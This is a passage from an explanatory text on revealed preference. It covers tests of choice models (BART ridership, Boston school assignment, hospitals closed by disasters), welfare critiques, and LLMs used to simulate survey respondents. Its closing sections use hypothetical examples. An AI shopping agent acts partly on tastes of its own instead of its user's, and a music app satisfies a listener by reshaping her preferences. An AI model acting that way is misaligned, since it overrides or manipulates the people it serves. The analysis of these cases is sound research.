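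## Checking predictions on new options and new conditions

In the eighth section, a café chain's ham sandwich sold equally well at prices of 1 and 2, because the more expensive one had better ham. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know about the ham fits a model to most of these customers' choices and tests it on the rest. In the model, price has no effect, and it correctly predicts that half the remaining customers will buy the sandwich. But if the chain raised the price of the ordinary sandwich from 1 to 2, only 27% would buy it.

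The test missed this error because the held-back customers faced the same prices and the same ham as everyone else. The learning-theory guarantees in the fourth section have the same limit, since they assume that future prices and budgets come from the same distribution as past ones.

### Five checks, from easiest to hardest

An analyst with a model of the lunch counter could test it in these ways:

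| Held back from the model | Example | Errors the check can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Some of each person's choices | Ana's Friday orders | The model fits accidents in her record |
| Some people | All of Ben's orders | The model fits its own customers but not similar ones |
| Some menus or prices | Days when soup cost 8 or sold out | Wrong price effects or wrong second choices |
| An option | A curry the counter has never sold | Important attributes missing from the record |
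| The conditions | The month after a rival café closes | Changes in who comes, what they notice or what they like |

A model can pass the early checks and fail the later ones. A model that gives each dish its own constant may predict Ana's Fridays well, but it has no constant for the curry. The later checks also require the analyst to supply more outside information, such as how many customers will come from the rival café. If the forecast fails, the error may be in this information rather than in the model's estimates of tastes.

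The usual score is the log-likelihood of the held-back choices, or equivalently the average loss from the fifth section. Suppose 60 of 100 customers take sandwich A. One model gave each of them a 60% chance of taking it, and another gave them a 90% chance. Both models predicted A as the most likely choice, so both were right 60% of the time. But the average loss is 0.67 for the first and 0.98 for the second, because the second gave only a 10% chance to the choice that 40 customers made.

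Calibration compares predicted probabilities with actual shares. When a well-calibrated model gives options a 90% chance of being chosen, people choose them about 90% of the time. But if half the customers always buy ham and the other half never do, a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of buying ham is perfectly calibrated and still useless for predicting any one person's order.

Neither score measures how well a model predicts what people will choose when an option disappears. In the coffee market of the eighth section, two models fitted the same shares, but one predicted that 29% of A's buyers would switch to B if A were removed, and the other predicted 66%. To tell the models apart, the analyst has to remove A or find a case where it became unavailable for another reason.

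### A new railway in San Francisco

Daniel McFadden set out to forecast ridership on BART, the San Francisco area's electric rail system, while it was still under construction. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that his own forecast was 6.3% and the outcome was 6.2%. He said his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport.

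Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, gives a fuller account of the test. Kenneth Train fitted a logit model to 771 workers' choices among driving alone, carpooling and two ways of using the bus. To add BART, he entered its costs and travel times and assumed that its unrecorded attributes matched those of the bus. He then compared the predictions with a sample of workers from after BART opened, first with every option and then without the option of walking to BART:

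| Way to work | Predicted, all options | Actual, all options | Predicted, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | | |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The last two columns exactly match the table printed with McFadden's article in Access (2002). The famous 6.3% prediction therefore appears to leave out the option the model predicted worst, which Train dropped after seeing the results. With all the options included, the model predicted that 12.3% would take BART, and 6.8% did. The sample had only about 630 people, so chance could have moved the actual 6.2% by about two percentage points either way.

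Train looked for the cause of the errors. One possible cause was the red-bus problem, because the model treated five overlapping ways of using public transport as unrelated. But two models that grouped these options still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the plain logit.

Two other explanations held up better. When Train refitted the model to the later sample, walking to BART was less attractive than walking to the bus, even after allowing for time and cost. Something the survey hadn't recorded was putting people off, and no data from before BART opened could have revealed it.

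The walking times to the bus were also wrong. Planners had calculated them from a network planned for 1980, which had more bus lines than existed in 1975. Average walks in the earlier data were 1.78 times as long, though the bus system had hardly changed. This error made the bus look more convenient than it was, whatever people's tastes were.

### New school menus in Boston

In 2014, Boston changed which schools each family could apply to. For a typical child entering the first of two kindergarten grades, the reform added three schools, removed sixteen and kept nine. In *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2018) tested forecasts they had committed to before families submitted their new rankings. They had set out their models and first predictions in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014). To their knowledge, nobody had tested a choice model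 on forecasts made in advance since BART.

They compared a logit and a mixed logit with a simple rule that needed no fitting. Under the rule, families prefer schools in a higher performance tier and, within a tier, the nearest school. For each model, they simulated which families would apply, how they would rank schools and how the lottery would break ties. They then ran the city's assignment procedure to forecast each neighborhood's access to good schools, travel distances and number of unassigned children. The procedure gives families no reason to misreport their rankings, so the rankings are good evidence of preference.

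For one of the two grades, the simple rule did as well as the choice models. To find out why, Pathak and Shi replaced their simulated applicants with the families who actually applied. The choice models then predicted both rankings and assignments better than the rule did. Refitting the models to the new rankings did not significantly improve their predictions, which suggests that tastes had stayed much the same. The original predictions had gone wrong mainly because the forecast of who would apply was inaccurate.

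A forecast can be wrong even when the model has tastes exactly right, because the number of applicants may differ from what the analyst expected. Suppose a school has 30 seats, and the model correctly predicts that 40% of applicants will rank it first. If the analyst expects 75 applicants, the analyst will forecast that 30 will rank it first and all of them will get in. If 100 actually apply, 40 will rank it first and 10 of them will miss out.

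The mixed logit did about as well as the plain one, perhaps because the data included each child's walking distance to every school and whether a sibling already went there. Boston was an easier test than BART in one respect, because the added schools already existed and families elsewhere in the city had been ranking them for years.

### Hospitals closed by disasters

American regulators judge hospital mergers partly by diversion ratios. The diversion ratio from hospital A to hospital B is the share of A's patients who would go to B if A were unavailable. If A has 20% of an area's patients, and B's share rises from 30% to 40% when A closes, the ratio is (40 − 30)/20 = 50%. A logit model in which everyone has the same tastes would predict 30/80 = 37.5%.

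Hospitals seldom close without warning, but *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) studies six that did. An earthquake closed one in California, tornadoes closed one in Georgia and one in Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York. The researchers fitted eight models to patients' choices from before each disaster and compared the predictions with 94 actual diversion ratios.

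All eight models underpredicted large diversions. When 20% of a closed hospital's patients went to a particular rival, the most flexible model predicted about 15% on average. Each further 10 percentage points of actual diversion added about 3.5 points to the error. A regulator who relied on these predictions could underestimate how much two merging hospitals competed.

The most flexible model, which sorted patients by zip code, age and illness, was the best on average at predicting where each patient would go. But it predicted diversion no better than a model with only travel times and a constant for each hospital.

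Differences in taste explain part of the error. People who used the closed hospital may have disliked traveling more than their neighbors did, and so switched to other hospitals nearby. When Raval and colleagues let the dislike of travel vary between patients, as in a mixed logit, the bias fell by 20% to 25%. They used the results of the closures to choose how much it varied, so the improved predictions aren't pure forecasts.

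Doctors' moves to other hospitals account for another part of the error. After Sandy closed NYU Langone, the most flexible model predicted that 7% of its patients would go to Lenox Hill Hospital, but 20% did. Lenox Hill had welcomed NYU's doctors, and 45% of the patients whom NYU's regular doctors admitted after the storm went there. A model of patients' past choices couldn't have predicted those moves. Full hospitals and damaged neighborhoods seem less important, since the errors were slightly larger when the researchers left out the worst-hit areas.

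In a companion paper, *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (2021), the same researchers found that machine learning predicted individual choices better than traditional models, but its advantage shrank when the closures changed patients' options.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

A poor score may mean that the model is bad or that people are hard to predict. In the fifth section's sandwich data, a coin toss gives an average loss of 0.693 and the fitted logit model gives 0.673. The gain looks tiny, but it is the largest possible with only prices. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore measure a model's error against the best achievable one:

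completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

With the coin toss as the baseline, the sandwich model's completeness is 1, the maximum. The score depends on what the record contains. If the analyst also knew which customers were vegetarian, the lowest possible error would probably fall, and the same model would be less complete.

A completeness of 1 isn't impressive here, because a model with two coefficients can fit any two shares. Fudenberg and other colleagues proposed a second measure, restrictiveness, to detect this kind of flexibility. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes how the analyst generates artificial data from a chosen set of possible patterns and checks how closely the model can fit the data. By this measure, the sandwich model isn't restrictive at all.

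If the shop also tries a price gap of 5 and 30% of customers take A, the best-fitting logit model has a completeness of about 98%. This is stronger evidence for the model than the earlier 100%, because the model could not have fitted shares of 60%, 40% and 60%. How much stronger depends on which patterns the analyst considers possible. If the analyst assumes that demand can only fall as the price rises, the model rules out much less.

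*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a stricter version of completeness, which scores the whole range of predictions a theory allows before anyone fits it to data. A logit model with unrestricted coefficients would score poorly, because most of the choice shares it allows are wrong. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) extends restrictiveness to language models by running them on artificial data, as is done with economic models.

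### Language models in place of people

Some researchers and companies now use language models to predict what a person would choose. The same checks apply, but a survey's results may have been in the model's training data, in which case the answers aren't really held back.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this by questioning GPT-5.4 before they published their human results. They showed pairs of life stories to 2,907 Americans, weighted to represent the adult population, and asked each person which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates, with random changes to details such as income and age at death. GPT-5.4 saw the same pairs.

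Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. A model can exceed the human agreement rate without understanding people better than they understand each other, because it can pick the more popular story every time. If 71% of people choose one story, two random people agree 59% of the time, while a model that always picks the more popular story agrees with 71% of them. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that a model that always identified the majority's true preference would have reached about 69% agreement, so GPT-5.4 came close to the limit.

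The harder test was whether GPT-5.4 made the same trade-offs as people. Relative to income, its direct answers gave 45% more weight to a longer life than people did and 31% less weight to hardship at work, though the human estimates were too imprecise to rule out an exact match. When the model reasoned first, it gave these two attributes 127% and 75% more weight than people did. Reasoning improved its predictions of choices but made its trade-offs less like people's. As with the hospitals, a model that predicted individual choices well could still get other things wrong.

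GPT-5.4 also didn't reproduce how people differ. It gave the same answer to a repeated pair more than 90% of the time, so asking it 100 times wouldn't produce a 71–29 split. Telling it a person's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight questions about their attitudes didn't meaningfully help. Other information may help more. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) reports that detailed context beyond demographics made a language model better at estimating how much people would need to be paid to give up various goods. People's own reviews also helped GPT-5 predict their purchases (see the sixth section).

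The life stories were hypothetical, so the study tests agreement with stated preferences. Market researchers' tests often have the same limitation. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) notes that language models give too narrow a spread of answers when asked for a number, so it has them answer in words and converts the words into ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 respondents, this method reached about 90% of the reliability of human answers. But *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the comparison was with survey answers, not purchases.

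Consistent answers from a model don't show that it predicts people's answers accurately. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat three times with people and generated 21 synthetic versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

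Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger used a stricter human benchmark in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Marketing Analytics*. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* that people stated the most they would pay for one of four products, and a randomly drawn price could then determine whether they bought it. Misstating that amount could therefore cost them money. Oetzel and Maiberger asked GPT models to answer as shoppers with characteristics similar to those of the human participants.

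The simulated shoppers' average willingness to pay was about 86% too high for a chocolate product, 3% too high for a glass bottle, and too low for earplugs. Some prompts included a price range that the human participants never saw. Removing the range changed the estimates a lot but didn't consistently make them more accurate. The researchers used different GPT versions for different products, so the results don't show which kinds of product are hardest to simulate.

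Even for the bottle, the spread of values differed enough to change the pricing results. Suppose five customers would pay at most 2 for a bottle and five would pay at most 4, while ten simulated customers would all pay at most 3, the same average. A shop that trusts the simulation will charge 3 and expect to take in 30, but only five people will buy, for a total of 15. It could have taken in 20 by charging either 2 or 4.

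## When choices misstate what people want

Ana eats candy from a bowl on her desk every afternoon. One morning she asks a colleague to take the bowl away. A model trained on her afternoon choices will correctly predict that she eats candy whenever it is within reach, but we can't use it to determine whether she is better off with the bowl or without it, because her choice to eat the candy conflicts with her choice to have it removed.

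Predicting what people choose is different from judging what is good for them. The forecasts of train riders and hospital patients in the last section only had to predict choices. But in the first section we concluded that a shopper was better off because she had passed up a bundle she could still afford, which assumes people choose what is better for them. In a passage that Meaning Labs' *Related Academic Work* quotes, Samuelson wrote that nothing in his 1938 paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by showing how the older theory had confused choice and welfare.

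### Commitments, customs and menus

Amartya Sen made the best-known case against inferring people's welfare from their choices, in essays published in 1973 and 1977. In the 1977 essay, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen.

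The first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, though he would have enjoyed the large one more. Sen called this commitment, which means acting on a principle even when another choice would leave you better off. He contrasted it with sympathy, where the other boy's pleasure would itself have made the first boy happier. Both motives lead to the same choice, so we can predict it without knowing which one he has, but we need to know to judge whether taking the small apple would leave him worse off.

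The 1973 essay made a similar point about customs. Suppose each of two fishermen would earn more by overfishing, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both held back than if both overfished. If custom makes them hold back, an observer might conclude from their catches that they prefer to catch fewer fish.

The available options can also change what a choice means, as they did for Erna, the dinner guest who wouldn't take the last apple. In another of Sen's examples, a man would rather have tea with an acquaintance than go home, but he goes home when the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. His choices violate the weak axiom, but he learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine, much as the diners in the sixth section learned something about the chef from seeing frog legs on the menu.

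Defenders of revealed preference reply that the analyst described the options badly. Having tea with someone who keeps cocaine in the house is a different option from simply having tea, and once the analyst records them separately, the contradiction disappears. This is a fair reply, but if every description includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus, and nobody can violate the axiom. The man in the first section who bought (4,2) one day and (2,4) the next would satisfy it too, because each bundle would count as a new option on each day.

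The philosopher John Broome suggested treating two options as different only if it would be reasonable to prefer one to the other. Under that rule, taking the last apple is different from taking one of several, but the day of the week makes no difference. However, someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, and they can't do that from the choices alone.

### One behavior, several explanations

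The same difficulty arises when people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the result of a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R).

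Suppose Ben orders pie whenever the lunch counter has both soup and pie. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ben wants | How he chooses | What he orders |
|---|---|---|
| Pie | Takes what he likes best | Pie |
| Soup | Takes what he likes least | Pie |
| Nothing in particular | Takes pie whatever he wants | Pie |

Some other explanations are testable. If Ben wants soup but always takes the first dish listed, reordering the menu will reveal it. No such test can rule out the three explanations in the table, because each can be extended to fit whatever he does next. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer knows how the person would act in every possible situation. Checking whether choices are consistent doesn't help either, since someone who always picks the worst option satisfies the weak axiom.

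Simplicity doesn't single out the sensible explanation, even though most people would dismiss the second and third as contrived and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behavior alone. "He does this whatever he wants" adds almost nothing to that description. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the second row, adds little more than two minus signs.

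A sensible explanation of someone's choices has to say which were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that gets such details right will probably be longer than one that ignores them, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part informally and call it a conjecture. Their results also assume a programming language in which steps like reversing a sign take little code.

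The possible losses are large. If two options can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to Ben, a helper who picks the wrong one could leave him 2 worse off than the other option would have. Tossing a coin limits his expected loss to 1, and a helper who can't rule out any of Ben's possible wants can't guarantee a smaller expected loss.

The analyst has to bring in some assumption about mistakes from outside the data. People do this all the time when they judge that a friend is acting against her own interests, and they often agree with one another. Standard revealed preference also relies on an assumption, that there are no mistakes, and the logit model allows only random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference "an often acceptable approximation", but it fails when mistakes are systematic.

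### What a default reveals

Defaults have a well-studied, systematic effect on choices. Suppose a company randomly assigns its new workers to two equal groups. Workers in the first group have to sign up to join the pension plan, and 40% do. The company enrolls workers in the second group unless they opt out, and 90% stay in. Random assignment should make the two groups' preferences similar, but taking their choices at face value would mean that most workers in the first group don't want the plan and nearly all in the second do.

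If nobody acts against the default just because it is the default, then 40% of workers would join under either procedure, 10% would stay out under either, and the other 50% follow the default.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would rank the plan only for workers whose choice doesn't depend on the default. They say a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. By this standard, the plan ranks above staying out for 40% of workers, ranks below it for 10%, and is unranked for the other 50%. So between 40% and 90% of workers are better off in the plan.

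These rankings can't form a cycle. If they did, whichever option a person chose when offered all of them at once would contradict one of the rankings, as with bundles A, B and C in the first section.

According to Bernheim and Rangel, any criterion that ranks more options will sometimes overrule what people choose. Bernheim defends this restraint in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* because theories about people's underlying objectives may rest on assumptions nobody can verify. But the method provides no guidance about the half of the workforce whose outcome depends on the company's choice of default.

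The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck proposed a way to say more in a 2020 paper. They start from the people whom the default doesn't affect and assume that their choices reveal their preferences. With s₀ for the share who join when they have to sign up and s₁ for the share who stay in when enrolled automatically, the share of these people who prefer the plan is

s₀ / (s₀ + 1 − s₁) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

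If the workers who follow the default have similar tastes, 80% of them prefer the plan too. They may well not, but the analyst can at least compare workers of the same age:

| | Younger half | Older half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join under either procedure | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Stay out under either procedure | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the default | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Share preferring the plan, among those the default doesn't affect | 67% | 86% | 80% |

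Most of the unaffected workers are older, and older workers like the plan more. Applying each age group's figure to everyone in that group gives an overall estimate of (67% + 86%)/2, or about 76%. On this estimate, of the 50 in every 100 workers who follow the default, automatic enrollment gives about 36 what they prefer. Requiring workers to sign up does so for the other 14.

This still assumes that people of the same age have the same tastes whether or not they follow defaults, and that the default changes only what people do. If joining takes hours of paperwork, it would be wrong to count inaction as a mistake for a worker who would gain little from the plan. Workers might also treat the default as the company's advice, and that advice might be good.

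### Engagement and what users say they value

Another remedy is to ask people what they want. Social media is a useful place to test this, because companies have enormous records of what users do and researchers can ask the same users about the same posts. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

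Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users that February. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all of these in random order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

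| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political out-group after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets, which suggests that they prefer its selection. When asked, though, users say they prefer it only slightly overall, and for political tweets they prefer the simple chronological list. One possible reason for the difference is that an angry reply counts as engagement just as a friendly one does. For tweets in general, however, engagement didn't suggest the opposite of what users said they preferred.

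Milli and colleagues also reranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A platform that followed stated preferences might therefore show people fewer views they disagree with.

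This is a rough guide to what such a platform would show, because there were only twenty tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Using a product while wishing it away

Sometimes people choose correctly and the conclusion about their welfare is still wrong. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied TikTok and Instagram among US college students. They describe the experiment, with more than 1,000 students, in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). Students said how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. A randomly drawn offer gave them a reason to answer honestly, like the randomly drawn prices in the last section. The researchers then asked about giving up the app together with other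 students:

| Who gives up the app for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while other participants are also asked to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

We can combine the first and last rows. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, a campus where everyone uses it is worth −$24. Being the only one to quit would cost her another $55, leaving her at −$79. She uses TikTok because −$24 is better than −$79. An economist who looked only at the $55 would count TikTok as a large benefit to her.

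The student is choosing the better of her two options, so she isn't making a mistake. She has never had the option of a campus without TikTok. Students who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more to have everyone quit, and including them raised the average payment to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

Among users who wanted the app gone but kept using it, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. For comparison, only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app.

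The share of users in this trap is less certain than the averages suggest. Measured by willingness to pay, 60% of TikTok users would rather have the whole campus quit, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. College students may also care more than others about what their friends are doing online.

A defender of revealed preference can fairly count this experiment as a success, because Bursztyn and colleagues found the trap by offering students a choice the market doesn't offer, with money at stake, and treating their answers as evidence of what they wanted.

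### Options people can't rank

All the methods so far assume that there is a preference to find. But someone choosing between two careers may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in one career would make her prefer it, but often it doesn't. Her preferences are then incomplete, and whichever career she takes, her choice will suggest a preference she doesn't have.

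To measure how common this is, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could say that they preferred one gamble, that the two were equally good, or that they didn't know. The researchers used these answers to estimate each person's preferences, predicted from them what the person would choose in a question she never saw, and paid her based on that predicted choice. Guessing could distort the estimates, so people who didn't know had a reason to say so.

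In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but this answer came up in only about 3% of all comparisons. When the gambles were more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people gave it at least once.

People who felt sure how likely a verb was reported the problem almost as often as those who didn't (36% versus 43%). The problem therefore seems to come mostly from people's tastes for risk, so giving them more information about the odds wouldn't help much.

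The same people also made the comparisons without the option of saying they didn't know. Violations of transitivity became far more common, and the pairs people had called equal or impossible to rank explained about a third of the violations. Between the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti see this as a sign that people's preferences are incomplete in ways they don't notice, but ordinary mistakes could produce some of it. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) found that about half its participants chose in ways that conflict with standard models of complete preferences.

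Even so, Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well in simple experiments, because so few comparisons are affected. This supports using most of the methods in the earlier sections, at least when the options are simple.

Where incomplete preferences are more common, an analyst can report a range. If 60% of people choose A over B and 20% of people can't rank them, the share who really prefer A is between 40% and 60%, depending on how the undecided chose. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, derive such bounds from group totals and apply them to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. In their model, each option has a lower and an upper utility. A voter who values one candidate at 3 to 5 and another at 4 to 6 can't rank them, but she ranks both above a candidate she values at 1 to 2.

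### Preferences as a target for AI systems

Developers train language models on people's choices between responses (see the fifth section). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to revealed preference theory and criticizes developers for using preferences in place of values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of this criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the view that an AI system is aligned with a person when it satisfies her preferences as far as possible, and with a group when it does the same for the group's combined preferences.

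One argument is that people work out their preferences from reasons and values as the need arises, so a preference that a model learns in one setting may not apply in another. A single reward number for each option also can't show that a person is unable to rank two of them. And when someone's preferences change, or conflict between home and work, it isn't clear which ones a system should satisfy.

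*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system can satisfy preferences by changing them. Suppose one music app learns that its listener loves jazz, while another plays nothing but jazz until its listener asks for it. Both apps now match their listeners' preferences perfectly, so they get the same score on a measure of preference satisfaction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. We already hold human professionals to such standards. A good accountant, for example, files an accurate tax return even if the client would prefer a false one. On this view, a rater who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a standard, so a developer who records her choice as a preference misinterprets it.

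The proposal still relies on choices, because the people who negotiate a standard will disagree and someone has to combine their views by a rule like those in the ninth section. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning rewards from people's choices can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. They present their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim to have settled the matter.

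An AI agent can learn what a person wants from her choices, her written instructions or both. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares such agents by how often they correctly predict her choices. That test can't show which agent would serve her better if she often chooses badly.

When the choices and the instructions conflicted, agents given both had to follow one or the other. Agents built on Claude followed the instructions significantly more often than those built on GPT, so how much weight an agent gives to what people say, compared with what they do, depends partly on which model it uses.

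### When an AI chooses for someone

If an AI agent does a person's shopping, its purchases may reflect her tastes or tastes of its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models its choices as a mixture of the two:

P(x) = α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv.

Here u is the weight of each option in the person's choices, v is its weight in the AI's own choices, and both sums run over the available options. Compliance, α, is the probability that the AI follows the person, and alignment is how similar u and v are. An AI whose tastes are quite different from the person's can behave perfectly as long as it complies, but a small drop in compliance could then do a lot of harm. Compliance hardly matters if their tastes match.

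Suppose the person's weights for A, B and C are 8, 1 and 1, the AI's are 1, 1 and 8, and α is 0.75:

| Available | Person's choices | AI's own choices | Observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 80% | 62.5%, 10%, 27.5% |
| A, B | 89%, 11% | 50%, 50% | 79%, 21% |

The observed odds of choosing A over B fall from 6.25 to 3.8 when C is removed. Under a single logit model they would stay the same, so the change suggests that the choices reflect two sets of tastes.

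If the analyst also knows the person's own choices, she can find α by subtracting the person's part. Subtracting 0.75 times the person's probabilities leaves 2.5% each for A and B on the first menu and 12.5% each on the second. The remaining odds of A to B are 1 to 1 on both menus, as they should be if the remainder comes from the AI's own fixed tastes. No other value of α makes the odds the same on both menus.

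If the analyst sees only the AI's purchases, she can usually still recover both the person's tastes and the AI's if there are at least four options, but she can't tell which set belongs to which. An AI that follows the person's tastes 75% of the time produces the same data as one that follows them 25% of the time, with the two sets of tastes swapped.

The method assumes that the person's own choices follow Luce's rule. Suleymanov notes that an experimenter can guarantee this by generating the person's choices artificially. Real people often break the rule, as in the red and blue bus example. An AI that accurately copied such a person could appear to have tastes of its own.

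An AI can also misread what is available and, for instance, order fish that has sold out. *Choice via AI* (2026) shows when an AI that may misinterpret menus will still recommend only available options, and when its recommendations will match the person's preferences.

Both models take the person's own preferences or choices as the standard. In Suleymanov's model, an AI that bought Ana candy every afternoon, as she would have herself, would count as perfectly aligned, even though she had asked for the bowl to be removed.
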